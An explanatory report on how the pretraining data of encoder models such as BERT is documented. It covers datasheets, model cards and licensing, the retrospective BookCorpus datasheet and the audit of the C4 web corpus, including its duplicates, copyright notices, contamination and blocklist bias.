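# Documenting the Pretraining Data and Permitted Uses of Released Encoder Language Models

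## What encoders are, and what datasheets and model cards ask

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and outputs numbers that represent it, rather than writing new text. Engineers use encoders to find passages close in meaning to a search query, to sort messages into categories, and to pick names and dates out of documents. A developer trains an encoder on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and often releases the model for others to download and adapt. The corpus affects how the model works for these users, who usually haven't seen any of it. Since 2018 researchers have proposed standard documents to accompany released data and models, so that users can find out where the text came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and what the model is suitable for.

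### Learning from hidden words

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google trained its BERT encoder to predict hidden words. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It then picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict.

In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", suppose the program picks the fourth token. It replaces "hairy" with a blank 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving, for example, "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. In each case, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the original fourth token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "hairy", which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's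 parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. It sometimes uses a random word or the original instead of a blank because blanks never appear once the model is in use. Since the input doesn't show which words have been replaced at random, the model has to keep a usable representation of every word.

If we hide "dog" instead, the encoder can use both "my" on the left and "is hairy" on the right. A decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, can use only "my". This restriction lets a decoder write text one token after another, but it also excludes the words on the right, which help when the task is to understand a text that already exists.

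The answers in this exercise come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can get. BERT's training made about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words. Devlin and colleagues describe this data in one short paragraph. They name two sources, a corpus of books and English Wikipedia, give a word count for each, and mention that they dropped Wikipedia's lists, tables and headers.

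To adapt the model to a task, a user adds one output layer and trains the model further on labeled examples. Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their results this way in at most an hour on a single Google AI processor. This short training time is a large part of why encoders spread, and it also means that the developer has little idea how people will use the model.

Decoders have since taken most of the attention, but encoders are still heavily used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, in March 2025 alone. (Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.) The paper also compares encoders and decoders trained in pairs on the same data. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another,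 even after the decoder received a further 50 billion tokens of hidden-word training. Decoders now hold the top spots on public leaderboards for embeddings, the vectors used to compare texts by meaning, which Weller and colleagues attribute to their being larger, better studied and trained for longer. The case for encoders therefore rests mostly on efficiency, since small ones perform well for their size at search and classification.

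### Datasheets, model cards and data statements

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets for the data that models learn from. The questions in their datasheet fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life.

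| Group | One of its questions, reworded | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did the creators make the dataset? | Getting creators to state their reasons and their funding |
| Composition | Does it identify subpopulations, for instance by age or gender? | Judging whether the data suit a task |
| Collection process | Did the people concerned consent to the collection and use of their data? | Bringing out notice and consent |
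| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | Did the creators keep the raw data too? | Checking whether the processing rules out some tasks |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Heading off foreseeable misuse |
| Distribution | Have third parties imposed copyright or other restrictions? | Knowing on what terms the data come |
| Maintenance | Will the creators correct errors or delete entries? | Making creators plan for upkeep |

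Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the datasheet questions with product teams and lawyers. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them among the other sections. On the advice of outside counsel, Gebru and colleagues also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations. They instead ask for facts, such as whether anyone notified the people in the data, and leave the legal conclusion to the reader. A completed datasheet therefore doesn't establish that a dataset is legally compliant, and Gebru and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove what the dataset contains either.

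A model card does a similar job for the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted one or two pages with nine fields:

- model details, including the developer, date, version and license
- intended use, including the users the developer had in mind and uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning groups of people or conditions across which performance may vary
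- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

An out-of-scope use can be as simple as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Most of the card concerns measured performance. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for details of the training data, but if the data are proprietary, they ask only for basic information, such as how the data divide among groups. One of their two sample cards, for a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, describes its training data as proprietary and adds a line on the sort of forums the comments came from. A developer can therefore fill in every field of a model card and still tell the reader little about the corpus. Mitchell and colleagues suggest attaching a datasheet or something like it.

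The model card format also fits a pretrained encoder less well than it fits the paper's examples, a smile detector and the toxicity classifier, each of which performs one task. Until someone trains an encoder like BERT for a particular task, its intended use is necessarily broad, and the error rates by group that the card is built around do not exist.

For language data there is a third proposal. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, wanted to know whose language a dataset holds. They ask for the reasons behind the selection of texts; the language variety, with a standard code and a description in prose ("English as spoken in Palo Alto, California"); the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of the speakers, a term that covers writers too; the same for the annotators who labeled the data; when, where and for what audience the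 speakers produced the texts; and genre and topic. This may sound fussy, but the starting point was low. Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of conference papers in which between 33% and 81% failed to name the language they studied. (It always appeared to be English.)

*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) sets out a revised version of the data statement, which adds a section on source datasets with links to their documentation and licenses. It also advises writing the statement even when information is missing, and saying that it is missing, which matters a good deal for web text.

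### Who the documents are for

The most obvious reader of a datasheet or model card is someone choosing a dataset or model. A model tends to do badly on text unlike its training text, and an engineer or purchasing officer cannot judge how similar the two are without a description of both.

Developers and outside auditors trace bias, usually after something has gone wrong. Bender and Friedman describe a 2017 case in which a system for scoring reviews rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings. The cause was the general text used to train the system's word vectors, in which "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. The restaurant reviews would not have revealed this. An encoder carries the same risk, because whoever adapts it sees their own labeled examples but not the billions of words it was pretrained on.

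Researchers want documentation so that they can reproduce results, and Gebru and colleagues hope a good datasheet would let researchers rebuild a dataset they cannot get. People whose writing or personal details are in the corpus, and those who hold rights in it, need to know this before they can object. Mitchell and colleagues note that people affected by a model's decisions might also use a model card to pursue remedies.

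The last reader is the creator. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to stop and think as they fill them in, ideally before collecting any data. Bender and colleagues recommend having an outsider ask the questions in an interview.

The proposals mostly argue for the benefits of documentation without measuring them. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) give some evidence of the harm poor documentation does, citing a survey of cases from 53 machine learning practitioners in which it helped cause data problems in 20%. They also warn that documentation can go out of date, burden researchers who have little money, and let people describe a harm instead of fixing it.

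The readers' interests also conflict. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet may expose the organization behind it to legal risk, and the entries most useful to a rights holder are presumably the ones a company's lawyers would most want left blank. Consistent with this concern, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public dataset records, found that creators filled in the sections on uses most fully, followed by motivation, and those on collection and processing least fully. The records therefore serve people choosing a dataset better than people whose data is in it, though laziness could explain this as well as caution.

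### Four meanings of "permitted use"

A user who asks what an encoder may be used for can get different answers from four sources. The developer's stated intended use is advice. The model's license is a legal grant, subject to any conditions the developer attached. The training data may be covered by separate licenses or agreements written by other people. The law also applies, regardless of what is in these documents.

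Suppose a university lab releases an encoder called Heron. Its model card lists searching news archives as the intended use and screening job applicants as out of scope. The lab releases the model under Apache 2.0, a license that allows almost any use, including commercial use. Most of the training text came from the web, but one part is a set of questions and answers whose owner allows only noncommercial use.

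A recruitment firm wants to rank job applications with Heron. The license allows this, but the model card advises against it. Because the firm is a business, the noncommercial terms on the questions and answers in Heron's training data may also be a problem, though they may have bound only the lab that copied them. Employment discrimination law applies to the firm whatever the license allows. A newspaper that wants to use Heron in an archive it sells access to has no applicants to discriminate against, and its use is consistent with both the card and the license. But it faces the same uncertainty about the noncommercial terms, which it could easily miss if the lab never listed its sources.

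That doubt has no general answer. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) write that legitimate use may depend on the licenses of the training datasets, the terms of service of their sources and the license of any model the developer started from. They add that the legal weight of each is still changing and differs by country, and they ask developers to document all three next to their own license. The lab could also have made its advice on job applicants a license condition, though Longpre and colleagues doubt how far courts would enforce one.

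Disagreements like Heron's occur in practice. DCLM is a corpus of web text from Common Crawl, a free archive of automatically copied web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) presents the corpus in its datasheet "solely as a research tool" and says that it is not for production systems. Yet the corpus is distributed under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with credit, and Common Crawl's terms of use also apply. DCLM supplied 49.1% of the tokens in the first and longest training phase of Weller and colleagues' encoders, so anyone who builds a product on those encoders faces the same question: does the research-only statement or the license count?

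### Why scraped text fits the forms badly

Datasheets are designed on the assumption that someone chose what went into the dataset and could have asked the people concerned. Bender and colleagues distinguish elicited text, which people produce when a researcher prompts them, from found text, which people produce for their own purposes and someone later collects. Scraped web pages are found text on a scale that makes asking people impossible, and Gebru and colleagues admit that creators of such datasets often cannot obtain consent or demographic details.

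The DCLM team answered all 59 questions in the datasheet questionnaire. They did not notify the people in the data, and there was no ethics review because the pages were already public. The corpus does not identify subpopulations, because it is unclear how one would divide raw web text that way. The team said the corpus might contain confidential material and answered yes for sensitive material. These answers are candid, but they give a prospective user very little to distinguish DCLM from any other large scrape.

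The team answered the question on consent by saying that, through Common Crawl, it respects robots.txt, a file in which a website states which of its pages automated crawlers may visit. But the site's operator writes that file, so someone who posted about an illness on a forum had no say in it. The team acknowledges that private material may have reached the web without the person's consent. Other curators claim less. In the datasheet for *Dolma* (2024), another large corpus, the Allen Institute for AI states that it did not collect consent or inform authors directly, though web server logs would show the crawler's visits. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which covers a corpus assembled from many smaller datasets, reports that consent varies from one to the next.

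Even owners who object to the use of their data have no single place to say so. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited a scraped collection of images and captions, looking for refusals in several places, including image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks. Each search found a largely different set of restricted items. The finding may not fully apply to text, which has no watermarks of that kind, but it suggests that a curator who checks only robots.txt will miss many refusals. Removing data afterwards is a partial remedy. A person must first find the page in the corpus, then send its web address to the curator, using a form at the Allen Institute or an email address for the DCLM team. Deleting the page from the corpus also doesn't change an encoder that has already trained on it.

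The curators of a scraped corpus decide how to filter it. The DCLM team applied lists of banned sites and banned words in web addresses, removed duplicates, and used classifiers to discard pages rated low quality. These rules determined whose writing stayed in, much as an editor's choices would in a smaller collection, so the questions on processing deserve the fullest answers for a scraped corpus. Bender and colleagues ask creators to name each filter and give the reason for it, which a curator can do without knowing anything about the millions of people who wrote the pages.

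## BERT and BookCorpus: a datasheet written years after release

*Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced Google's public release of BERT on November 2, 2018. Datasheets and model cards were then new proposals, and the BERT team published neither. The only description of the training text was one paragraph long. About a quarter of that text came from BookCorpus, a collection of ebooks that other researchers had made for another purpose and barely described. Nobody published a systematic account of the books until May 2021, and by then developers had trained more than thirty well-known language models on them.

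### Two short descriptions

Devlin and colleagues reported using 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They explained that they chose whole documents over collections of shuffled sentences so that they could extract long continuous passages. Their paragraph on the data doesn't give the date of the Wikipedia copy or the terms under which they obtained the books. The introduction to the code's README file on GitHub mentions only "a large text corpus (like Wikipedia)".

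The gaps in BERT's documentation matter less for Wikipedia, which publishes its license and keeps old versions of its articles, so an outsider can come fairly close to reconstructing the text Google used. For information about the books, a reader had to follow a citation to the paper that introduced BookCorpus.

In *Aligning Books and Movies*, Zhu, Kiros and colleagues (2015) wanted to match film scenes to passages in the novels they were based on. For this they needed a model that could judge whether a line of subtitles and a sentence in a book had similar meanings. They trained an encoder, of an older design than BERT's, to turn each sentence into a vector, from which a second component tried to reconstruct the neighboring sentences. This method requires a lot of continuous prose but no labels, and free ebooks were a convenient source.

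They summarized the collection in six statistics:

- 11,038 books
- 74,004,228 sentences
- 984,846,357 words
- 1,316,420 different words
- a mean of 13 words per sentence
- a median of 11 words per sentence

Zhu and colleagues describe the books in a few lines alongside these numbers. The books came "from the web" and were "free books written by yet unpublished authors". The team kept only books of more than 20,000 words because shorter stories might be noisier. The books fell into 16 genres, and the paper gives counts for four of them, the largest being romance with 2,865 books. It does not name the website, the collection dates or any license.

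The makers of BookCorpus documented their paper's other dataset in more detail. It consisted of 11 films that annotators had matched to books by hand. They described it film by film in a table and reported that the annotators spent 90 hours on it. This is understandable, since the paper was about matching films and books, and BookCorpus was a means to that end. They had no particular reason to expect that Google would train BERT on BookCorpus three years later.

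### How the datasheet came about

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*, wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus. They took the term "documentation debt" from Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who had applied it to training data in general earlier that year. The debt arises when researchers build on a dataset without describing it, so that someone has to describe it later with less information. Bandy and Vincent released a first version in May 2021 as *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and a revised one at a conference later that year.

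They answered all the questions in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet and added some of their own, such as who wrote the books and who paid for them. They worked from three collections:

- the original BookCorpus, which they call the 2014 version, although their datasheet gives the period of collection as unknown
- BookCorpusOpen, a replacement that Shawn Presser assembled from free ebooks available in August 2020
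- Smashwords21, their own catalog of every book listed on Smashwords, the self-publishing site from which the books in all three collections came

The original BookCorpus has no structured information about authors or subjects, so Bandy and Vincent could not count them directly and used two later collections to make estimates.

Zhu and colleagues had stopped distributing BookCorpus, and on their web page they told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent downloaded the original files from the creators' website through a security vulnerability, which they then reported. They found a folder of full texts sorted by genre and two large files with one sentence per line.

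### What the files contained

Many of the 11,038 books were duplicates. Bandy and Vincent counted how often each book occurred, and their counts add up to the total that Zhu and colleagues reported.

| Copies of each book | Different books | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

The published figure was a count of files, and 3,853 of them, or 35%, were extra copies. The evidence for this is strong, because Bandy and Vincent first matched files by name and then compared their contents with a program that finds differences between texts. The copies were identical for all but five of the 2,930 repeated books, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BookCorpus*, which reproduces their results. Bandy and Vincent inspected those five by hand. One, *Third Eye Patch*, was in both the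 thriller and science fiction folders, in versions that differed by 30 lines. All five had copies in more than one genre folder, so the makers probably collected the books genre by genre and saved a book again each time it came up.

Bandy and Vincent doubt that the duplicate books did much harm to the original film project, but the duplicates could matter more for BERT. Google made about 40 passes over the data, so if it had the same files, it trained BERT about 200 times on a book with five copies and about 40 times on a book with one. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected the encoder.

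Other files had too little text. Bandy and Vincent found 98 that were empty. Although the makers had set a minimum of 20,000 words, 655 files were shorter and 291 had fewer than 10,000, which suggests that many books had lost part of their text. Some of the empty files may instead correspond to books that the makers removed after the first collection.

The genres are also uneven. Romances made up 26% of the files by the makers' count, which includes duplicates. Bandy and Vincent found romance heavily over-represented compared with BookCorpusOpen, and suggest this is because romance sells well in the self-publishing market. But BookCorpusOpen comes from the same market, so this doesn't fully explain the difference. The makers' length requirement may account for some of it.

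It is hard to say how much this affects BERT. If romances were of average length, they supplied about 6% of its training words. Some were explicit. Bandy and Vincent cite one that its author marked as adults-only and that Smashwords lists under the tags "alpha male" and "submissive female". They worry that a model trained on many such books would write pornographic text or repeat gender stereotypes. BERT is an encoder and doesn't write text, so only the second worry applies, through the words it learns to associate with men and women. Bandy and Vincent also found words from a standard list of obscenities in 984,028 sentences, about 1.3% of the total. That count covers everything from mild swearing to slurs, so it is at best a rough guide to offensive content.

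### The terms printed in the books

Ebooks often begin with a copyright notice, and the scraping software copied many of these along with the stories. One sentence, forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes", occurs 111 times in the sentence files. Another, which describes the book as free but forbids reproducing, copying and distributing it, occurs 109 times. In the most frequent notice listed in the dataset card, which occurs 788 times, the author asks readers who have not bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy their own copy.

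These are counts of sentences and don't convert into a number of books. Duplicates may inflate them, and a search for exact sentences misses notices worded differently. Still, they are direct evidence that the makers of BookCorpus gave away books whose authors had expressly forbidden it. As far as Bandy and Vincent know, the corpus never had a license that might have alerted users to these restrictions.

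The legal consequences are less clear. Bandy and Vincent base their conclusion on a plain reading of the notices, and they ask copyright specialists to examine the question further. Posting the files on a website conflicts most obviously with the notices. Training a model on the files is a different act, and Bandy and Vincent note that the American fair use doctrine has protected some related uses in machine learning.

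Some authors have since started charging for their books on Smashwords, but they cannot withdraw the free copies from BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the 7,185 books to current Smashwords listings and found that 323 of these, or 12%, were no longer free. Buying all 323 would have cost $930.18 in April 2021. The true number is presumably higher, since they could not check the other 4,505 books.

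How many authors does this concern? The files don't identify them in any consistent way, so Bandy and Vincent made an estimate from Smashwords21, in which 29,272 authors had written 65,556 free books. They multiplied this ratio by the number of different books in BookCorpus and arrived at about 3,490 authors. But they made a slip in the multiplication, using 7,815 books where their own count is 7,185:

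- as published: 29,272 ÷ 65,556 × 7,815 ≈ 3,490
- corrected: 29,272 ÷ 65,556 × 7,185 ≈ 3,208

The corrected figure is still rough because it is based on the 2021 ratio of authors to free books, which may have been different when the makers collected BookCorpus. A few authors probably wrote much of the text. Among the free books in Smashwords21, the most productive tenth of authors wrote 59% of the words.

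### What a late datasheet can recover

Anyone who has the files can count them, compare them and read the notices inside. Bandy and Vincent could also correct the dataset makers' description of the books' writers as "yet unpublished", since the writers had self-published their books. They identified the funders from the acknowledgments in the 2015 paper, which list Google among the sponsors.

The reasons for the makers' choices are harder to recover. Zhu and colleagues explained the 20,000-word minimum, but Bandy and Vincent noticed that Smashwords offers a filter for books "Over 20K words" and suspect that the exact number came from there. They could not find out which of the 2015 paper's seven authors had collected the books, how the team had cleaned the text, or whether it had kept the raw files. The makers might have remembered some of this, but while Bandy and Vincent wrote to them about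 the security vulnerability, the datasheet cites no answers from them on these points.

Information that the makers never saved is also difficult to replace. Bandy and Vincent wanted to know which religions the books covered, but the original files have no subject labels. They found that books about Christianity were overrepresented in Smashwords as a whole, and books about Islam in BookCorpusOpen. We can't tell from this which religion, if any, was overrepresented in the original BookCorpus.

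It is unclear which copy of BookCorpus Google used. The files that Bandy and Vincent obtained match many of the statistics in Zhu and colleagues' 2015 paper, so they are probably the original corpus or very close to it. But Zhu and colleagues counted 985 million words, and Devlin and colleagues counted 800 million. Removing the duplicates would not explain the difference, because it would leave only about 640 million words if the repeated books were of average length. Perhaps the two teams counted differently, for instance with and without punctuation marks. In that case BERT probably trained on the duplicates too, though someone at Google would have to confirm this.

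Consent cannot be recovered at all. A researcher who fills in a datasheet before collecting books can still ask their authors for permission, but Bandy and Vincent could only record that nobody had asked. They cite a 2016 Guardian article in which one Smashwords author told the journalist Richard Lea that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". The article appeared two years before BERT, so the problem was public knowledge when Google chose its training data.

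Bandy and Vincent acknowledge that they themselves violated the terms of hundreds of books by copying and analyzing the files for the datasheet. They considered this necessary because so many people were using models trained on the corpus, and they called on the field to make amends to the authors. The book trade took notice only after chatbots had become popular. In May 2023, two years after the datasheet first appeared, Cader (2023) reported the findings to publishers in *Those Fancy Large Language Models Were Trained On eBooks From Smashwords*.

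### The model card today

Most people who download BERT are unlikely to come across the datasheet. They see the model card, Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, which covers the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. Hugging Face staff wrote the card, and they note in a disclaimer that the BERT team had not written one. The card is older than the datasheet. A note in the model's file list, Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased*, shows that staff moved the card there from an earlier location. The change history of a closely related model, Hugging Face's *bert_uncased_L-12_H-768_A-12*, dates the same move to December 11, 2020, five months before Bandy and Vincent released the first version of the datasheet.

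The model card describes the training data in one sentence, as BookCorpus, a set of "11,038 unpublished books", and English Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues had called the authors unpublished, which was already doubtful, but the card applies the word to the books. The sentence links to the BookCorpus makers' web page, where the corpus is no longer available.

In the model card's section on intended uses, Hugging Face recommends fine-tuning BERT for tasks that use a whole sentence, such as classification and question answering, and using a decoder to generate text. This is sensible technical advice, but the section doesn't warn against uses that could harm people, such as screening job applicants. The card lists the license as Apache 2.0, which covers Google's model but doesn't settle the rights to the books it was trained on.

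Hugging Face writes in the model card that BERT can make biased predictions even if its training data could be called "fairly neutral". As a demonstration, it has the model fill in a job in two sentences. The top five guesses for a man are carpenter, waiter, barber, mechanic and salesman. For a woman, they are nurse, waitress, maid, prostitute and cook. Hugging Face also warns that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version of the model. The example is vivid and the warning is useful, but two sentences are too few to measure the bias, and Hugging Face does not try to trace it to the training text. Bandy and Vincent's findings about the books make "fairly neutral" difficult to defend.

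The security company Protect AI lists changes to the model's files in *google-bert / bert-base-uncased*, including three edits made to the card after the datasheet came out. buio added a table of BERT's variants (*Added model variations section*), and mixx fixed a typo (*Update README.md*, 2022). Hugging Face accepted the last edit, PrisinMike's *Update README.md* (2022), in October 2022. None of the three corrected the number of books, and the card still has no reference to the datasheet, the duplicates or the copyright notices.

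Hugging Face also has a separate page for the corpus, *bookcorpus*. An April 2024 copy of the page linked to the datasheet but had "More Information Needed" in many fields. By August 2026 someone had filled in most of them from Bandy and Vincent's work, including the count of 7,185 books and the lack of consent. The added text evidently follows the first version of their datasheet, since it lists 438 books as no longer free, at a total price of $1,182.21, while the revised version lists 323. The licensing section refers readers to the Smashwords terms of service.

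Few people are likely to see the corrected page. It recorded 6,718 downloads of the corpus in a month, while Hugging Face's *BERT community*, the page for the whole family of models, showed 41.8 million for this version of BERT alone in June 2026. The old description has also spread to Microsoft's model catalog, where the 11,038 unpublished books appear in both Azure AI's *bert base uncased* and Azure AI's *distilbert base uncased*, the entry for a smaller model derived from BERT. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a chapter of its course, recommends the card of another BERT version, Hugging Face's *bert base cased*, as "well-crafted", although that card has the same phrase about fairly neutral data. That card does name its sources, but the training data field is blank in Hugging Face's *bert base chinese*, a model with 783,846 downloads in a month.

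Hugging Face now describes its BERT models as historical. The 41.8 million downloads are less than half the 90 million that Weller and colleagues reported for March 2025. Monthly counts are noisy, so this may not be a real decline, but BERT remains in heavy use eight years after its release. BookCorpus also still circulates, though its makers withdrew it. Datamaestro's *Text Datasets*, the catalog of a tool that fetches research data, offers it from files stored on Hugging Face, and IBM still uses it to train search models.

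## C4: documenting a web scrape by examining its contents

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, has 365 million documents, compared with the 11,038 files Bandy and Vincent went through to describe BookCorpus. Google made C4 in 2019 to train T5, an encoder-decoder model, and published every cleaning rule it had applied. That was far more than it had published about BERT's data, but readers still couldn't tell from the rules what was in the corpus. In 2021 researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and several other organizations searched the text to find out.

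### From web archive to training corpus

Common Crawl copies part of the web every month and releases the text of the pages without their markup. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, put the monthly output at about 20 terabytes. Most of it was menus, error messages, repeated text and gibberish rather than natural language. They took the April 2019 snapshot and cleaned it with simple rules. They don't state the order in which they applied the rules, but the language filter is the natural place to start.

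| Step | Rule | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Keep a page only if a language detector gives at least a 0.99 probability that it is English | Pages in other languages, and English pages the detector is unsure about |
| Lines | Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark; drop it if it contains "Javascript" | Menus, headings, and warnings to turn on Javascript |
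| Pages | Drop a page with fewer than five sentences, the phrase "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket | Very short pages, placeholder text and computer code |
| Blocklist | Drop a page that contains any word on a public list of "bad" words | The whole page, whatever the word means there |
| Deduplication | Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once | Repeated passages, such as standard notices |

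Google released the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, ran them and posted the results for others to download. They offered three versions, which differ in the filters applied.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language filter only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
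| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The line, page, blocklist and deduplication rules together removed two thirds of the English documents and almost nine tenths of the tokens. The blocklist alone removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. Those documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the ones that remain. We'd expect this from a rule that drops a page for a single blocked word, since a longer page is more likely to contain one.

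In their introduction, Dodge and colleagues mistakenly give 365 million as the number of internet domains in C4. Their table gives it as the number of documents, and they define a document as the text from a single web address. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) later confirmed this in *What's In My Big Data?*, counting 364,868,892 documents from 15,668,300 domains, or about 23 documents per domain.

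Raffel and colleagues tested the cleaning by training the same model on C4 and on a version with only the language filter. The model trained on C4 did better on all seven of their measures, scoring 71.36 rather than 68.04 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But they switched off all the other filters at once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the blocklist contributed to the improvement.

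### Where the pages came from

Dodge and colleagues documented C4 at three levels: the metadata, the included text and the text that the filters excluded. They want the makers of other web-scraped corpora to do the same.

For the metadata, they started with web addresses. The largest source by tokens was patents.google.com, and another patent site was in the top ten. Other large sources were Wikipedia, newspapers such as the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, the broadcaster Al Jazeera, scientific publishers, and the investment advice site Fool.com. The corpus also has 33.9 million tokens from US military websites, which they mention in their abstract, though this is only about 0.02% of the corpus. C4's pages are spread across many sites, and by Elazar and colleagues' count, even the site with the most pages supplies less than 0.05% of the total.

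Web pages often have no reliable date, so Dodge and colleagues dated each page by when the Internet Archive first recorded its address. In a sample of a million addresses, 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older pages. The archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses. The dates are also approximate, because the archive sometimes first records a page months after it was written.

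Of 175,000 pages checked for hosting location, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Hosting location is an imperfect guide to where a page was written, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space in an American data center. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

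### What the text contained

Raffel and colleagues describe C4 as "reasonably clean and natural English text", but some of it is machine-generated. Google's patent site automatically translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language. Software also extracted the text of some older patents from scanned paper, misspelling some words and dropping others. Dodge and colleagues treat the tenth as an upper limit on the share that was machine-translated, because applicants can sometimes file their own translations. It amounts to fewer than 10,000 patents, a tiny part of the corpus. However, they looked for machine-generated text only on this site, so their result can't be used to estimate how much C4 contains overall.

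Test-set contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, could affect more people. It may inflate a model's test score. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

In one group of tests, the model writes a text, such as a summary, which the grader compares with a reference answer. C4 contained between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference answers, depending on the test set. Both extremes come from the same collection of Reddit posts, the low one for long summaries and the high one for short ones, so much of the variation is due to length. A short sentence is more likely to occur somewhere on the web by chance. But many of the matches were not trivial. In one test set of news summaries, 15.49% were in C4, including a sentence reporting that two men had been found liable for the Omagh bombing at a civil retrial.

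Encoders are mostly evaluated on a different kind of test, in which the model reads a text and picks a label. For GLUE, a standard set of such tests, the share of input texts found in C4 ranged from 1.8% to 53.6%. Both extremes again come from one test, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. The lower figure is for the questions and the higher one is for the sentences. Dodge and colleagues found no case in which C4 included the labels along with the inputs, even though people have posted many of these test sets on GitHub. This helps anyone comparing encoders, because an encoder trained on C4 may have seen the test inputs but not their labels.

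Dodge and colleagues also looked in C4 for a source of model bias. A question-answering model based on T5 tended to link "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. The researchers say they haven't shown that the text caused the model's bias, but the result suggests that the choice of websites matters.

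### What the blocklist removed

C4 was filtered by deleting whole documents based on a blocklist first used to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. Wrongly blocking a word did little harm in that earlier use, because a user who got no suggestion could still type the word.

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the rest were hate speech, but others concerned medicine, law, religion or infant care.

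To see whose English the list removed, they used a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets. It estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four varieties of English.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The model was built for tweets and may misclassify longer web pages. It also classifies the writing, not the writer. But such errors alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of almost seven to one between the top and bottom rows.

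For words that name identities, the evidence is less complete. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) ÷ ( P(term) × P(removed) ) ]

The value is zero if the blocklist removes documents with the term at the same rate as documents in general, and it rises as the term becomes more closely tied to removal. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. These scores rank the terms but aren't removal rates, so we don't know what share of the documents mentioning "gay" the blocklist deleted. In a hand check of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore text the list was meant to catch,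 but a large minority was deleted by mistake, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. Google built the vocabulary from the filtered text, so it has no token for "sex", and the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

### Audits of larger corpora

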